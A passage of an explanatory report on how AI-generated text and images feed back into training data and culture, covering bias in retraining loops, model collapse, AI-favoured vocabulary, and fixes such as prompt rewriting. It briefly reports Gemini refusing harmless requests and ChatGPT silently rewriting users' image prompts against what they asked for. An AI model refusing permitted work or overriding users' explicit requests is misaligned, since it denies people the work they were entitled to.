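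Nearly all of the fall in MMLU also came from repeated training on a small set of biographies. After four extra rounds, the model trained on new endings had lost 8.3 points, and the human-only model had lost 7.6. The fall was much larger in the version that wrote from scratch, which ended at 24.6%, no better than guessing.

The gender gap, however, didn't widen in the control. Proskurina and colleagues also ran both versions restarting from the same earlier model in every round. Across all four set-ups, each of the 20 rounds on generated text produced a wider gap than any human-only round. This is good evidence that generated biographies made the model more biased.

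The evidence that the bias keeps growing is weaker. In the version that wrote from scratch, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost all the way back. With restarts, the gap in the new-endings version jumped to 17.5 in the first round and then moved between about 14 and 18 without a clear trend. Other measures were also uneven. SoFA, a score for gender stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 with new endings. On the CrowS-Pairs test, the model favored the stereotypical sentence 57.8% of the time before the loop, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five.

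With new endings, attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the net rise in the squared gaps. By the fifth round, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female attorneys, whom it tended to label as paralegals. It recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, whom it tended to label as physicians. This resembles Taori and Hashimoto's healthcare example, although here the biographies usually contained enough information to identify the profession.

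The loop had no fresh human data, because the opening words came from the same biographies every time. Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives no limit in that case. A large model that is also trained on billions of new human-written pages might behave quite differently.

### Training on generated pictures

The best-known test with pictures, *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024), found no consistent growth in bias. The researchers started with nearly 2.8 million captioned photos from the web. They had Stable Diffusion make a new picture from each caption, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photos with these pictures. They trained a picture-text matching model on each mixture and tested how well it handled photos of different groups of people.

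As the share of generated images in the training data rose, the model became more uneven in how well it found photos of different age groups. The gap between women and men shrank on some tests, and the gap between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. About half of the results showed no clear pattern. In a separate test of two captioning models, a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one and ended where it began, at 2.2, for the other.

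Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photos were already lopsided, so replacing them with similarly lopsided ones changed little. They took some of their test photos from a widely used collection that has 7,466 pictures of men and 3,314 of women. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which may have kept the models from learning much about gender or age. The second reason will matter less as image generators improve.

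A third reason is probably that Chen and colleagues used human captions as prompts, and many captions say whether the person is a man or a woman. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion adds far less gender bias with such captions than with short job prompts. Chen and colleagues' pictures may therefore have had little extra gender bias to pass on. Pictures that people make with short prompts could have much more.

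The experiment also replaced the photos only once, and the models it trained don't make pictures. It can't show what happens when each new image generator is trained on the previous one's pictures over several rounds.

### How variety disappears

Most research on retraining is about lost variety and quality. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *model collapse* for the damage that builds up when each model trains on the previous model's output. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

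Chance alone can eliminate rare kinds of stories when models are retrained on generated media. Suppose one bedtime story in a thousand is about a lighthouse keeper, and a model that matches this rate exactly writes a thousand stories to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them has a lighthouse keeper. In that case, the next model doesn't learn to write such stories, and neither does any later model trained only on generated stories. If this goes on long enough with no new human data, only one kind of story is left.

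Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a model of bell-curve data is repeatedly retrained on its own output, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. The average also drifts further and further from its starting point in a random direction, so retraining can create a directional bias even if no single round favours one side.

But chance reduces variety very slowly when datasets are large. With a million samples per generation, halving the variance of a bell curve would typically take about 700,000 generations. Sharpening with a mild *g* of 1.1 divides the variance by 1.1 each generation, which halves it in about seven. If models noticeably lose variety within a few generations, the way developers tune them and select their outputs is more likely to be the cause than random sampling.

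Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is even smaller than the Qwen model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text clearly worse when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed a random 10% of it into each generation's training data.

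The later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, a sign of narrowing. They also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. The test probably exaggerates what would happen with ordinary chatbots, because it used beam search, the method that was less stable in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment.

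### The dispute over keeping the old data

In most of the early experiments, each model's output replaced the previous data, whereas on the web, older data remain after a model is trained. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which reported that a model's average error on real data stops growing if generated data accumulate alongside the original data, but grows without limit if they replace it. Schaeffer co-wrote both papers.

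The wandering average drifts much less if each new batch is added to the earlier data than if it replaces that data. If every batch is the same size as the original and replaces the last, the typical distance between the average and its starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. After 100 generations, it is ten times what it was after one. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the data when it is added, and the hundredth only a hundredth, so each new error has less effect on the average. The typical distance then never exceeds 1.3 times what it was after one generation, however many follow.

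A constant bias can keep growing even when the developer keeps all the earlier data. In the last row of the first table, the developer does this but adds no new human data, and the bias grows from 2 points to 10.4. Random errors partly cancel, as the biases of independent illustrators do, but a model's bias has the same direction in every batch, so it adds up. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is therefore much less reassuring about constant bias than about random errors.

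Keeping the old data slows the narrowing. With a *g* of 1.1, the tenth model has roughly 39% of the original variance if each model trains only on its predecessor's output, and 76% if the developer keeps every batch. If half of each new batch comes from people, the variance never falls below about 83%.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In a 2023 experiment, for instance, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image model on real and generated faces. An error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the model got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error stopped growing.

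The same difference helps explain a more alarming result. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that even 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. An error that levels off above zero is consistent with both this claim and Gerstgrasser and colleagues', because the model never fails but eventually stops benefiting from more data.

In other recent work, the results depend heavily on the assumptions. According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), keeping old data prevents collapse under certain technical conditions. Without those conditions, collapse can come arbitrarily quickly even when old data is kept. The paper's examples of quick collapse are artificial, though, because they require a tiny change in the model's settings to produce a huge change in its output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging a retraining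 loop by its average result over many runs, because a developer can run only one. In its experiment, any single run was certain to lose all variety eventually.

Theorists have also moved towards studying more realistic retraining loops. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies what happens when human and generated data arrive together and developers keep all of it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that learn from one another. It defines collapse as any result much worse than training on the same amount of natural data would give, which is a stricter standard than counting only unlimited growth in error as collapse.

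By 2026 researchers largely agreed on the main points. A retraining loop with no human data ends in collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists keeping real data in the training set as a way to reduce the damage. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on the web to lose some rare content but not to fail outright, and they say it is unclear how much will be lost or how quickly. That loss is more relevant to estimating what a population sees, but most of the proofs deal with average error, which is a poor measure of it.

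### Narrowing with a model that makes no mistakes

Variety can shrink even if training is perfect and users' tastes never change. Castro and colleagues extend their theory of users who weigh effort against taste to a series of models. Each new model learns exactly what the last model's users produced and treats it as the range of what people want.

At first everyone uses the AI. Users who accept its default output create a tall spike at the average, which contains more than 60% of outputs in every round of the simulations. Users who steer the AI create smaller humps on either side. The next model learns both the spike and the humps. Steering it towards an unusual taste now takes more effort, so fewer people do it. The humps also attract nearby outputs, so for a while people may cluster around a few options instead of one.

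The ending depends on the people with the most unusual tastes:

- If no taste lies beyond some fixed distance from the average, every output ends up identical after a finite number of rounds. Even the most unusual user can lose only so much by accepting the default, and steering eventually takes more effort than that.
- If there is no such distance, the outputs never become fully identical in a finite number of rounds, because someone always has enough to gain from steering. The variety may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe it does for a bell curve but haven't proved it.
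- If extreme tastes are so common that their variance is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too.

Any real population has a most unusual member, so the first case is arguably the realistic one. But the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds required, which could be very large if tastes vary widely enough.

The narrowing of outputs has a limit if people can work without the AI. As the outputs narrow, users with unusual tastes start doing the work themselves, and the next model learns from what they make. That model is useful to them again, so they return and the narrowing restarts. In one simulation, the variance falls, recovers within a couple of rounds and falls again. Castro and colleagues prove that the variance always stays above some positive level.

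Very few people may be enough to sustain this protection. In that simulation, working alone takes so much effort that only users more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, or about 1 in 600 on a bell curve, would prefer it to a fully uniform default. The protection would weaken if those people lost the skill to work alone.

The kind of human data a developer adds matters more than the amount. In another simulation, everyone uses the AI, and the original variance is 1. Adding data from the most unusual 1% of people in every round keeps the variance at 0.57. Adding data from the half of the population closest to the average instead keeps it at only 0.05, because the model already produces similar data. A developer who filters out odd or extreme pages to improve quality could remove the data that preserve variety.

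Making models easier to steer can also help, if it happens soon enough. Castro and colleagues show that variety can return in full if the effort users need to steer a model falls quickly from one model to the next. If it falls too slowly and users' tastes have a fixed range, the outputs can become identical first, after which users' instructions no longer affect them.

This theory covers only narrowing, since the loop starts with an unbiased model. It also leaves out everything that happens between a user's output and the next training set, including what developers choose to remove.

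### What developers do with generated web data

*Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative economy, reports that the large companies have mostly not disclosed how much generated content they filter out of their training data. It also reports mixed evidence on whether recent models have become more uniform.

Schaeffer and colleagues believe that leading developers train on more data for each new model, filter it better and keep the old data. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three generations. The researchers also say that leading companies already have large collections of text from before generated text became common. This account is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the industry, and they don't document what any company currently trains on. They expect the human share of the available data to keep falling.

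Removing all generated text would be difficult. If half of a collection of English pages were generated, deleting every page flagged by a detector as accurate as Visokay and colleagues' would leave a collection that was still about 22% generated. With a *d* of 2 points, this would lower the limit from 4 points to about 2.6. Imperfect filtering could therefore still be worthwhile, unless the human pages it removes are the unusual ones.

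Developers can recognise their own models' output more reliably if they watermark it. Taori and Hashimoto describe how Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their translation model would be trained on its own output. A company's watermark doesn't help it recognise text from a competitor that uses a different mark or none. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that most proposed remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model made the data or has labels to check the data against. None of these assumptions holds for an ordinary web page.

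Developers also use models to make training data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents a tool for doing this, and cites a project to generate trillions of tokens as well as a set of invented American personas matched to real-world distributions. Unlike developers who scrape generated pages by accident, those who generate data deliberately know where it came from and can check it against a baseline. Matching the personas to census figures could even reduce a directional bias, but it wouldn't by itself make the stories about those personas more varied.

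## A worked estimate, checked against a measured change in word use

Suppose that in web pages written by people, half of the doctors are men, and that language models make 60% of their doctors men. The models then have a skew of 10 percentage points against the text they displace. If users pass on 70% of it, men make up 57% of the doctors in the AI text that reaches the web. About 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026. If those pages mention doctors as often as other pages do and get as many readers, men's share of the doctors people read about is

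0.24 × 57 + 0.76 × 50 ≈ 51.7%

Multiplying the skew, the pass-through and the share gives the same shift of about 1.7 points (10 × 0.7 × 0.24). On the sites that other sites link to most, only about 12% of pages contain AI text, so the shift there is about 0.8 points.

Retraining could increase both shifts. If each round of training added the full 10 points, and a quarter of the new training data came from models, the skew would approach a limit of 10 / (1 − 0.25), or 13.3 points. The shifts would then be at most about 2.2 and 1.1 points. Both figures are probably too high, because a model inherits some of its skew from human-made data, and a skew measured today already includes any effect of earlier retraining.

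### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time, keeps the others at 10 points, 0.7 and 24%, and assumes no retraining unless stated. The low pass-through value comes from the experiment with the slanted writing assistant, and the high value applies to text that nobody reviews. The shares are Pew Research Center's count for English pages and the higher estimate by Visokay and colleagues.

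| Input | Low value | High value | Shift with low value | Shift with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | 5 points | 20 points | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Pass-through | 0.35 | 1 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Share of exposure | 10% | 33% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Generated share of new training data | None | 50% | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |

Because the inputs multiply, a 10% error in the skew, the pass-through or the share changes the answer by 10%. The skew adds the most uncertainty here because it has the widest range relative to its size, varying fourfold. But an auditor can measure the skew for one topic with a few thousand outputs. The largest remaining uncertainty is then in the share of exposure, and auditing a model can't reduce that uncertainty.

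The shift is 0.2 points if the first three inputs are all at their low values, and 6.6 if they are all at their high values. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and the logarithms of the inputs follow bell curves centred on these ranges, the shift has a 95% chance of being between about 0.4 and 3.1 points. The estimate of 1.7 is therefore precise enough to rule out a 10-point change in what people read, but not to distinguish a 1-point change from a 2-point one.

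### Common errors

Several mistakes can move the answer further than any of these ranges:

- Using uploads for views. If Deezer's AI-generated tracks had a 10-point skew, their share of uploads (about half on peak days) would suggest a shift of 5 points, but their share of streams (1–3%) would suggest only 0.1 to 0.3.
- Counting a baseline difference twice. Suppose half of real doctors are men, human-written pages show 60%, and AI pages show 65%. If AI pages make up 24% of the total, men's share rises to 61.2%, which is 11.2 points above the workforce. Someone who measures the AI skew against the workforce (15 points), multiplies it by 24% and adds the result to the existing 10 points will get 13.6.
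- Applying a laboratory effect to a whole population. Applying the 28% from the experiment with pictures of parliaments to a 10-point skew gives a change in beliefs of 2.8 points, but those participants had just looked at a page with nothing else on it. Applying it to the 1.7-point shift gives 0.5 points, and even that assumes the effect lasts.
- Assuming that every model leans the same way. If a quarter of the AI text came from a model with a 10-point skew towards women, the net skew would fall to 5 points and the shift to 0.8.

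### Counting the words that models favour

Researchers can test this kind of estimate on scientific abstracts, because the abstracts are dated and every word in them can be counted. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analyzed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word, they drew a straight line through the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, and extended it to 2024. They call the use above that line *excess vocabulary*.

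"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio changed much less, but it appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words appeared unusually often, and nearly all of them were about subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, and nearly all of them were style words.

If AI caused all the excess use of the word "potential", at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with a language model. Combining words raises this minimum. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts containing at least one of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights", and found an excess of 13.4 percentage points. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points. They conclude that authors used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

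The true share was probably much higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts would have contained a marker word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this with

share ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, and dividing it by 0.67 gives a minimum of 25%. With a set of words so large that almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, the minimum should be close to the true share. Applied to nearly 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025, the method gave these estimates:

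| AI-assisted share | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Papers with AI assistance in any main section | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passages from the main sections | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

By the end of 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of AI somewhere, but only about 40% of passages did. Using 89% as the share of AI-assisted text would more than double the estimated shift. Similarly, the 24% of web pages that contain AI text can't be treated as the share of web text that is AI-generated, since some of those pages also contain human text.

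These figures depend heavily on the method. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published papers with text they had a model write. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that the results of this approach depend on the prompts and models used. For computer-science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's team estimated 18%, while Geng and Trotta estimated 35%.

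Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found a similar gap between two ways of counting words. For Korean abstracts from 2026, a method like Kobak's gave a minimum of 33%, while Holzwarth's gave 72%. Lee also cites Topaz and Bahl's objection that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many texts involved AI. Surveys give some support to the higher figures. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, for example, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

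The change is smaller outside science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. In English, the 20 words most associated with AI became 25.5% more common. Across all 34 languages, AI-associated words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparable words became 4.5% less common. In eight of the languages, however, the AI-associated words became less common.

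### Predicting the change in abstracts

A fair test needs a figure for chatbot use that doesn't come from counting words. In a mid-2023 survey by Ng and colleagues, which Holzwarth and colleagues list, 22% of 2,165 PubMed authors said they had used a chatbot to write or edit manuscripts. Papers take months to appear, so 22% is a reasonable guess for the share of abstracts published in early 2024 that were written or edited with a chatbot.

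The measure of skew comes from *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024). Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They then identified 21 words that the model overused and that had become much more common in PubMed by May 2024, with no obvious explanation such as a new disease. They repeated the writing task with a later model, GPT-4o-mini.

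The predictions below add skew × 0.7 × 22% to each word's rate in 2020. All figures are uses per million words.

| Word | 2020 | Predicted, GPT-3.5 | Predicted, GPT-4o-mini | Measured, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 28 | 4 | 14 |
| intricate | 6 | 30 | 54 | 44 |
| emphasizing | 8 | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| advancements | 12 | 60 | 73 | 47 |
| underscores | 5 | 13 | 165 | 45 |
| All 21 words | 55 | 216 | 700 | 333 |

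For the 21 words together, the method gets the order of magnitude right. The rise predicted from GPT-3.5 is 58% of the measured rise, and the rise predicted from GPT-4o-mini is 2.3 times the measured rise. The predictions for individual words are much less accurate. For "underscores", GPT-3.5 gives about a fifth of the measured rise and GPT-4o-mini gives four times the measured rise. An estimate for one kind of picture, such as pictures of doctors, is more like the estimate for a single word, so it could be wrong by a similar factor if the auditor tests a different model from the one people use.

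The test has other weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini came out after the counts ended, so it can't have written any of these abstracts, and its column shows only how much the choice of model matters. Juzek and Ward chose the words partly because their use had risen, and almost all were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The survey counted authors, some of whom may have used AI on only a few of their papers. Many authors ask a model to polish a draft, which may add fewer of these words than having it write the whole abstract.

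### From writing to speech

Word counts can't show whether a person or a model chose "delve". A scientist might have picked the word up from ChatGPT and typed it unaided. Speech helps separate the two explanations, as long as people aren't reading aloud.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude speech read from a script. The latest version of the study started with 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept those with at least two speakers who took turns. People then rated short clips on a scale from clearly scripted to clearly spontaneous, using signs such as filler words, repetitions and hesitations. A classifier trained on those ratings was about 90% accurate on clips it hadn't seen. After both filters, 824,634 episodes were left.

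To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues built a *synthetic control*, a weighted combination of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that its trend matched that of "delve" before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the control, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The share was about 30% above the control in education and business, but slightly below it in sports.

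The rise extended to other words. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them by a clear margin. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly. The researchers repeated the test with 28 false release dates for ChatGPT, all earlier than the real one, and found no such pattern.

Some scripted episodes must have passed the filter. If they made up a tenth of the total and had originally used "delve" as often as the rest, the word would have had to become more than five times as common in them to produce the whole 44% increase. "Delves" rose far more than that in scientific abstracts, so the filter alone doesn't rule out scripted episodes as the cause of the whole increase.

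An experiment with 496 people makes adoption more plausible. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words this way, but it does not show that they keep them for months.

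Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found weaker evidence in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. The combined frequency of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23%, while their synonyms barely changed. Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, but only five rises were statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it is so rare in speech that the rise was not significant. Even after the rise, it came up about once in 230,000 words, or 26 hours of talk.

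Anderson and colleagues collected equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, but Lex Fridman's episodes became much longer. His podcast supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so a change in whose speech they counted could explain part of the result. They also leave open whether AI caused the change or word use was already shifting in that direction.

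Adoption on this scale would explain very little of the change in how often rare words appear in abstracts. If scientists had started to write "delves" 44% more often on their own, that would account for less than 2% of its excess in 2024. For common words, a much smaller relative change could matter. The common adjective "potential" had the largest excess of any style word in abstracts, but it became 12% less common in Anderson's podcasts (not a significant change), so there is no sign that people adopted it in speech.

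### Words that became known as signs of AI

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) examined 1.3 million abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. In March and April 2024, several papers named words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" as signs of AI, and from April these words became less common. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors removed the words that might reveal their use of AI and overlooked the ordinary ones.

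Newer models may also have caused the fall. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and GPT-4o-mini used "delves" only about an eighth as often as GPT-3.5 in Juzek and Ward's test. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for newer models to explain it. Their argument holds for the first months, but timing can't distinguish the two causes after May. Lee found that the favoured words in Korean abstracts changed between 2025 and 2026 in step with new generations of models, which suggests that models contributed heavily to the later changes.

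Speech followed a similar course. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in podcasts around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business podcasts. Speakers may have begun to avoid a word that made them sound like a chatbot. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls.

The estimated share of AI-assisted biomedical abstracts rose from 31% to 53% while the use of "delve" fell, so anyone who tracked AI use by counting that word alone would have concluded that AI use was falling.

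### What carries over to pictures and stereotypes

Scientific writing shows that the habits of a few models can change a whole field's output within two years, by roughly the amount that the skew and the share predict. There is also some evidence that people carry those habits into what they say without AI. Both findings make it more plausible that a skew in generated pictures changes what people see, and perhaps what they later make themselves.

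Beliefs may be harder to change than vocabulary. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes no effort and doesn't contradict anything the speaker knows, whereas a belief that most doctors are men may conflict with experience. Someone who talks to a chatbot can also reuse its words within minutes. Most people who see a generated picture never make one, so it can affect later pictures only through viewers' expectations or through the few people who produce media.

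A small skew in pictures would also be harder to detect. Researchers noticed "delves" because hardly anyone had used it before. A rise from 50% to 55% in men's share of pictured doctors is closer in size to the 5.2-point excess in the use of "potential". That excess is visible only because PubMed has more than a million dated abstracts a year and a stable earlier trend, and no such record exists for the pictures people see.

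The decline of "delve" may be the part of the case that applies least to biased images. People could avoid the word because a single use was enough to raise suspicion. A single picture of a male doctor looks ordinary, so a slight bias towards men in pictures of doctors is more like "significant", a word whose use kept rising.

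## Ways to reduce the effect, and what each costs

Halving the skew, the pass-through or the share of exposure would halve the shift in what people see. Developers can change the skew for every user at once, but a bad correction would also affect every user. Lowering the pass-through takes effort from users, and lowering the share of exposure means hiding media that some people want.

### Targets and prompt rewriting

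A picture of one doctor shows either a man or a woman, so no single picture can represent all doctors. Developers have to aim for a *distribution target*, the proportions they want over many outputs, which is different from making each output look balanced. Suppose the target for engineers is 16% women, matching the US engineering workforce, and a model makes pictures of one engineer each in sets of four. About half of the sets will show no women. If the developer replaces one man with a woman in each of those sets, women's share of all the pictures rises to 28%.

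An easy way to reach a target is *automatic prompt rewriting*, in which a program adds details to a request before the image model receives it. "A firefighter" might become "a female firefighter". If a model shows 60% men by default, adding "female" to one prompt in six brings the share down to 50%. But the developer has to keep checking the model's default share. If an update makes the model balanced without the rule, the same rule will produce only 42% men.

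In July 2022, OpenAI began applying a new technique to prompts that described a person without giving race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users in an internal test were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Taken literally, this means that at most about 8% said so before the change. The result doesn't show how often each race or gender appeared afterwards, or whether those proportions matched any target.

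*ChatGPT image bias*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben obtained from ChatGPT in December 2023. They told ChatGPT to specify people's gender and ancestry in image descriptions, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". With five ancestries, each would get 20%, a mix found in hardly any country. The rule had disappeared by January 2024. That month, a developer complained that a request for a child named Kate making pizza with friends had been rewritten to make the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern.

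According to Popular AI, OpenAI later acknowledged in a March 2025 document on image generation that the model's choices may not match a particular culture or place, and said that explicit preferences should take priority.

Much of the harm from automatic prompt rewriting falls on users who want a specific image. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts to reproduce target images. Rewriting their prompts removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. That figure covers rewriting in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of diversity instructions alone. Rewriting also helped with some other tasks. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its Responses API can at least read the rewritten prompt, so an auditor can check what was added.

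### The Gemini episodes

In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let its chatbot Gemini make pictures of people. Gemini drew racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* describes screenshots in which users asked for a white person and got someone who wasn't white. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating people.

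*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives Google's explanation that it had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests that should not show a range. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and testing (Michigan Public, 2024). Testing a short list of historical prompts would probably have exposed the false scenes before launch.

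A correction reaches as many people as the skew it replaces, and it can shift the mix further. Men make up 92% of US firefighters. Suppose human-made pictures match that figure, a quarter of the pictures people see are generated, and users pass on 60% of any skew. A model that shows 97% men shifts the overall mix 0.75 points toward men. An instruction to show equal numbers of men and women shifts it 6.3 points toward women. This is progress for someone who wants equal shares, but for someone who wants the pictures to match the workforce, the error is now about eight times as large.

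Google could react quickly because a single picture showed the mistake. No single picture would show that a rule was producing 45% women instead of 50%, so a small error in a target could last as long as the skew it was meant to fix.

In August 2026, users accused Gemini of racial bias in its answers about people of different nationalities, as Euronews' *¿Es racista la IA de Google?* (2026) reports. The English headline, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026), gives an idea of the contrast they objected to. That contrast resembles an ordinary stereotype more than the false history of 2024. Users' examples can't show how often this happens. To measure that, an auditor would need to send the same request many times, changing only the nationality.

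### Cheaper steering and personalisation

Users can correct a skew without anyone choosing a target for them, but even much better controls leave a lot of the skew in place. In Castro and colleagues' theoretical model, with the settings used earlier, cutting the effort of steering to a quarter reduces the share of users who accept the default from 61% to 46%. The same change reduces the share of a small bias that unaware users pass on from 76% to about 52%. Castro and colleagues suggest saved instructions, voice control and personalisation to make steering easier. In their simulations, such tools preserve more variety when they make steering easier for the people with the most unusual tastes.

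Personalisation saves effort by starting from what the system already knows about someone. Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Brings Free Personalized Gemini AI Images to Millions of Users*, reports that Google made personalised pictures free for eligible US users in June 2026, with privacy controls for Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Users therefore have to share personal data. The benefit also depends on whether the system learns the relevant preference. For example, a person's emails may show that they love sailing, but not how many of the doctors in generated pictures they think should be men.

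Personalisation can also hide a skew from outside auditors, who usually test a model with new accounts. If new accounts get 50% men but established users get 60% on average, the audit will miss a 10-point skew. An average can also hide skews that cancel out. If half of the users get 70% men and the other half get 30%, the overall mix is balanced even though every user sees a skewed one.

Auditors could create accounts with different histories, but testing ten kinds of account to within 2 percentage points takes about 24,000 pictures for a single job. They would also have to guess which histories matter. Companies can count what they send to real users, so personalisation would be much easier to trust if they published those totals or let auditors check them. Without that, personalisation gives users a little more control over a skew but leaves outsiders unable to measure it.

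Checking whether different groups get different pictures requires data on who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, extends an exception that previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Companies behind other AI systems may now also use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The bias must be one that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, so a mild bias in pictures of doctors might not qualify.

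### Several options, and more human work

Offering several outputs helps only if they differ. If four in five of a model's bedtime stories are about a lost animal, there is a 41% chance that four independent attempts will all be about one. The developer therefore has to ask for variety. For example, having the model list several answers with their probabilities restored much of the lost variety in the Tulu 3 test. This requires more computing from the developer and more reading from the user.

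People can also preserve variety by using AI for suggestions and doing most of the work themselves, but they may have little personal reason to. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulate people who each try to copy the most skilled person around. Most fall short, but a few get lucky and surpass the original, and the next generation copies them. Let α be the typical shortfall, β the spread of the results and *N* the number of people. The best skill then rises in each generation by about

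β × (ln *N* + 0.58) − α

The simulation assumes that letting AI do most of the work halves both α and β, which also halves the rate of progress. It also assumes that using AI only for help reduces α by 20% and β by 5%. If the first term is 10 and α is 6, progress per generation is 4 without AI, 2 when AI does most of the work and 4.7 when it only helps.

In the simulation, people who let AI do most of the work are ahead at first, but the others overtake them after 18 generations. When individuals copy whoever is doing better, everyone still ends up letting AI do most of the work, because the average person gains from it immediately. Zhong and colleagues find that more careful use can survive if people learn mostly within separate groups and the more successful groups spread their habits. A school or publisher could conceivably act as such a group. However, the percentages are assumptions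 and the simulation measures skill on a single scale, so it is better evidence that a conflict of interest exists than of how large it is.

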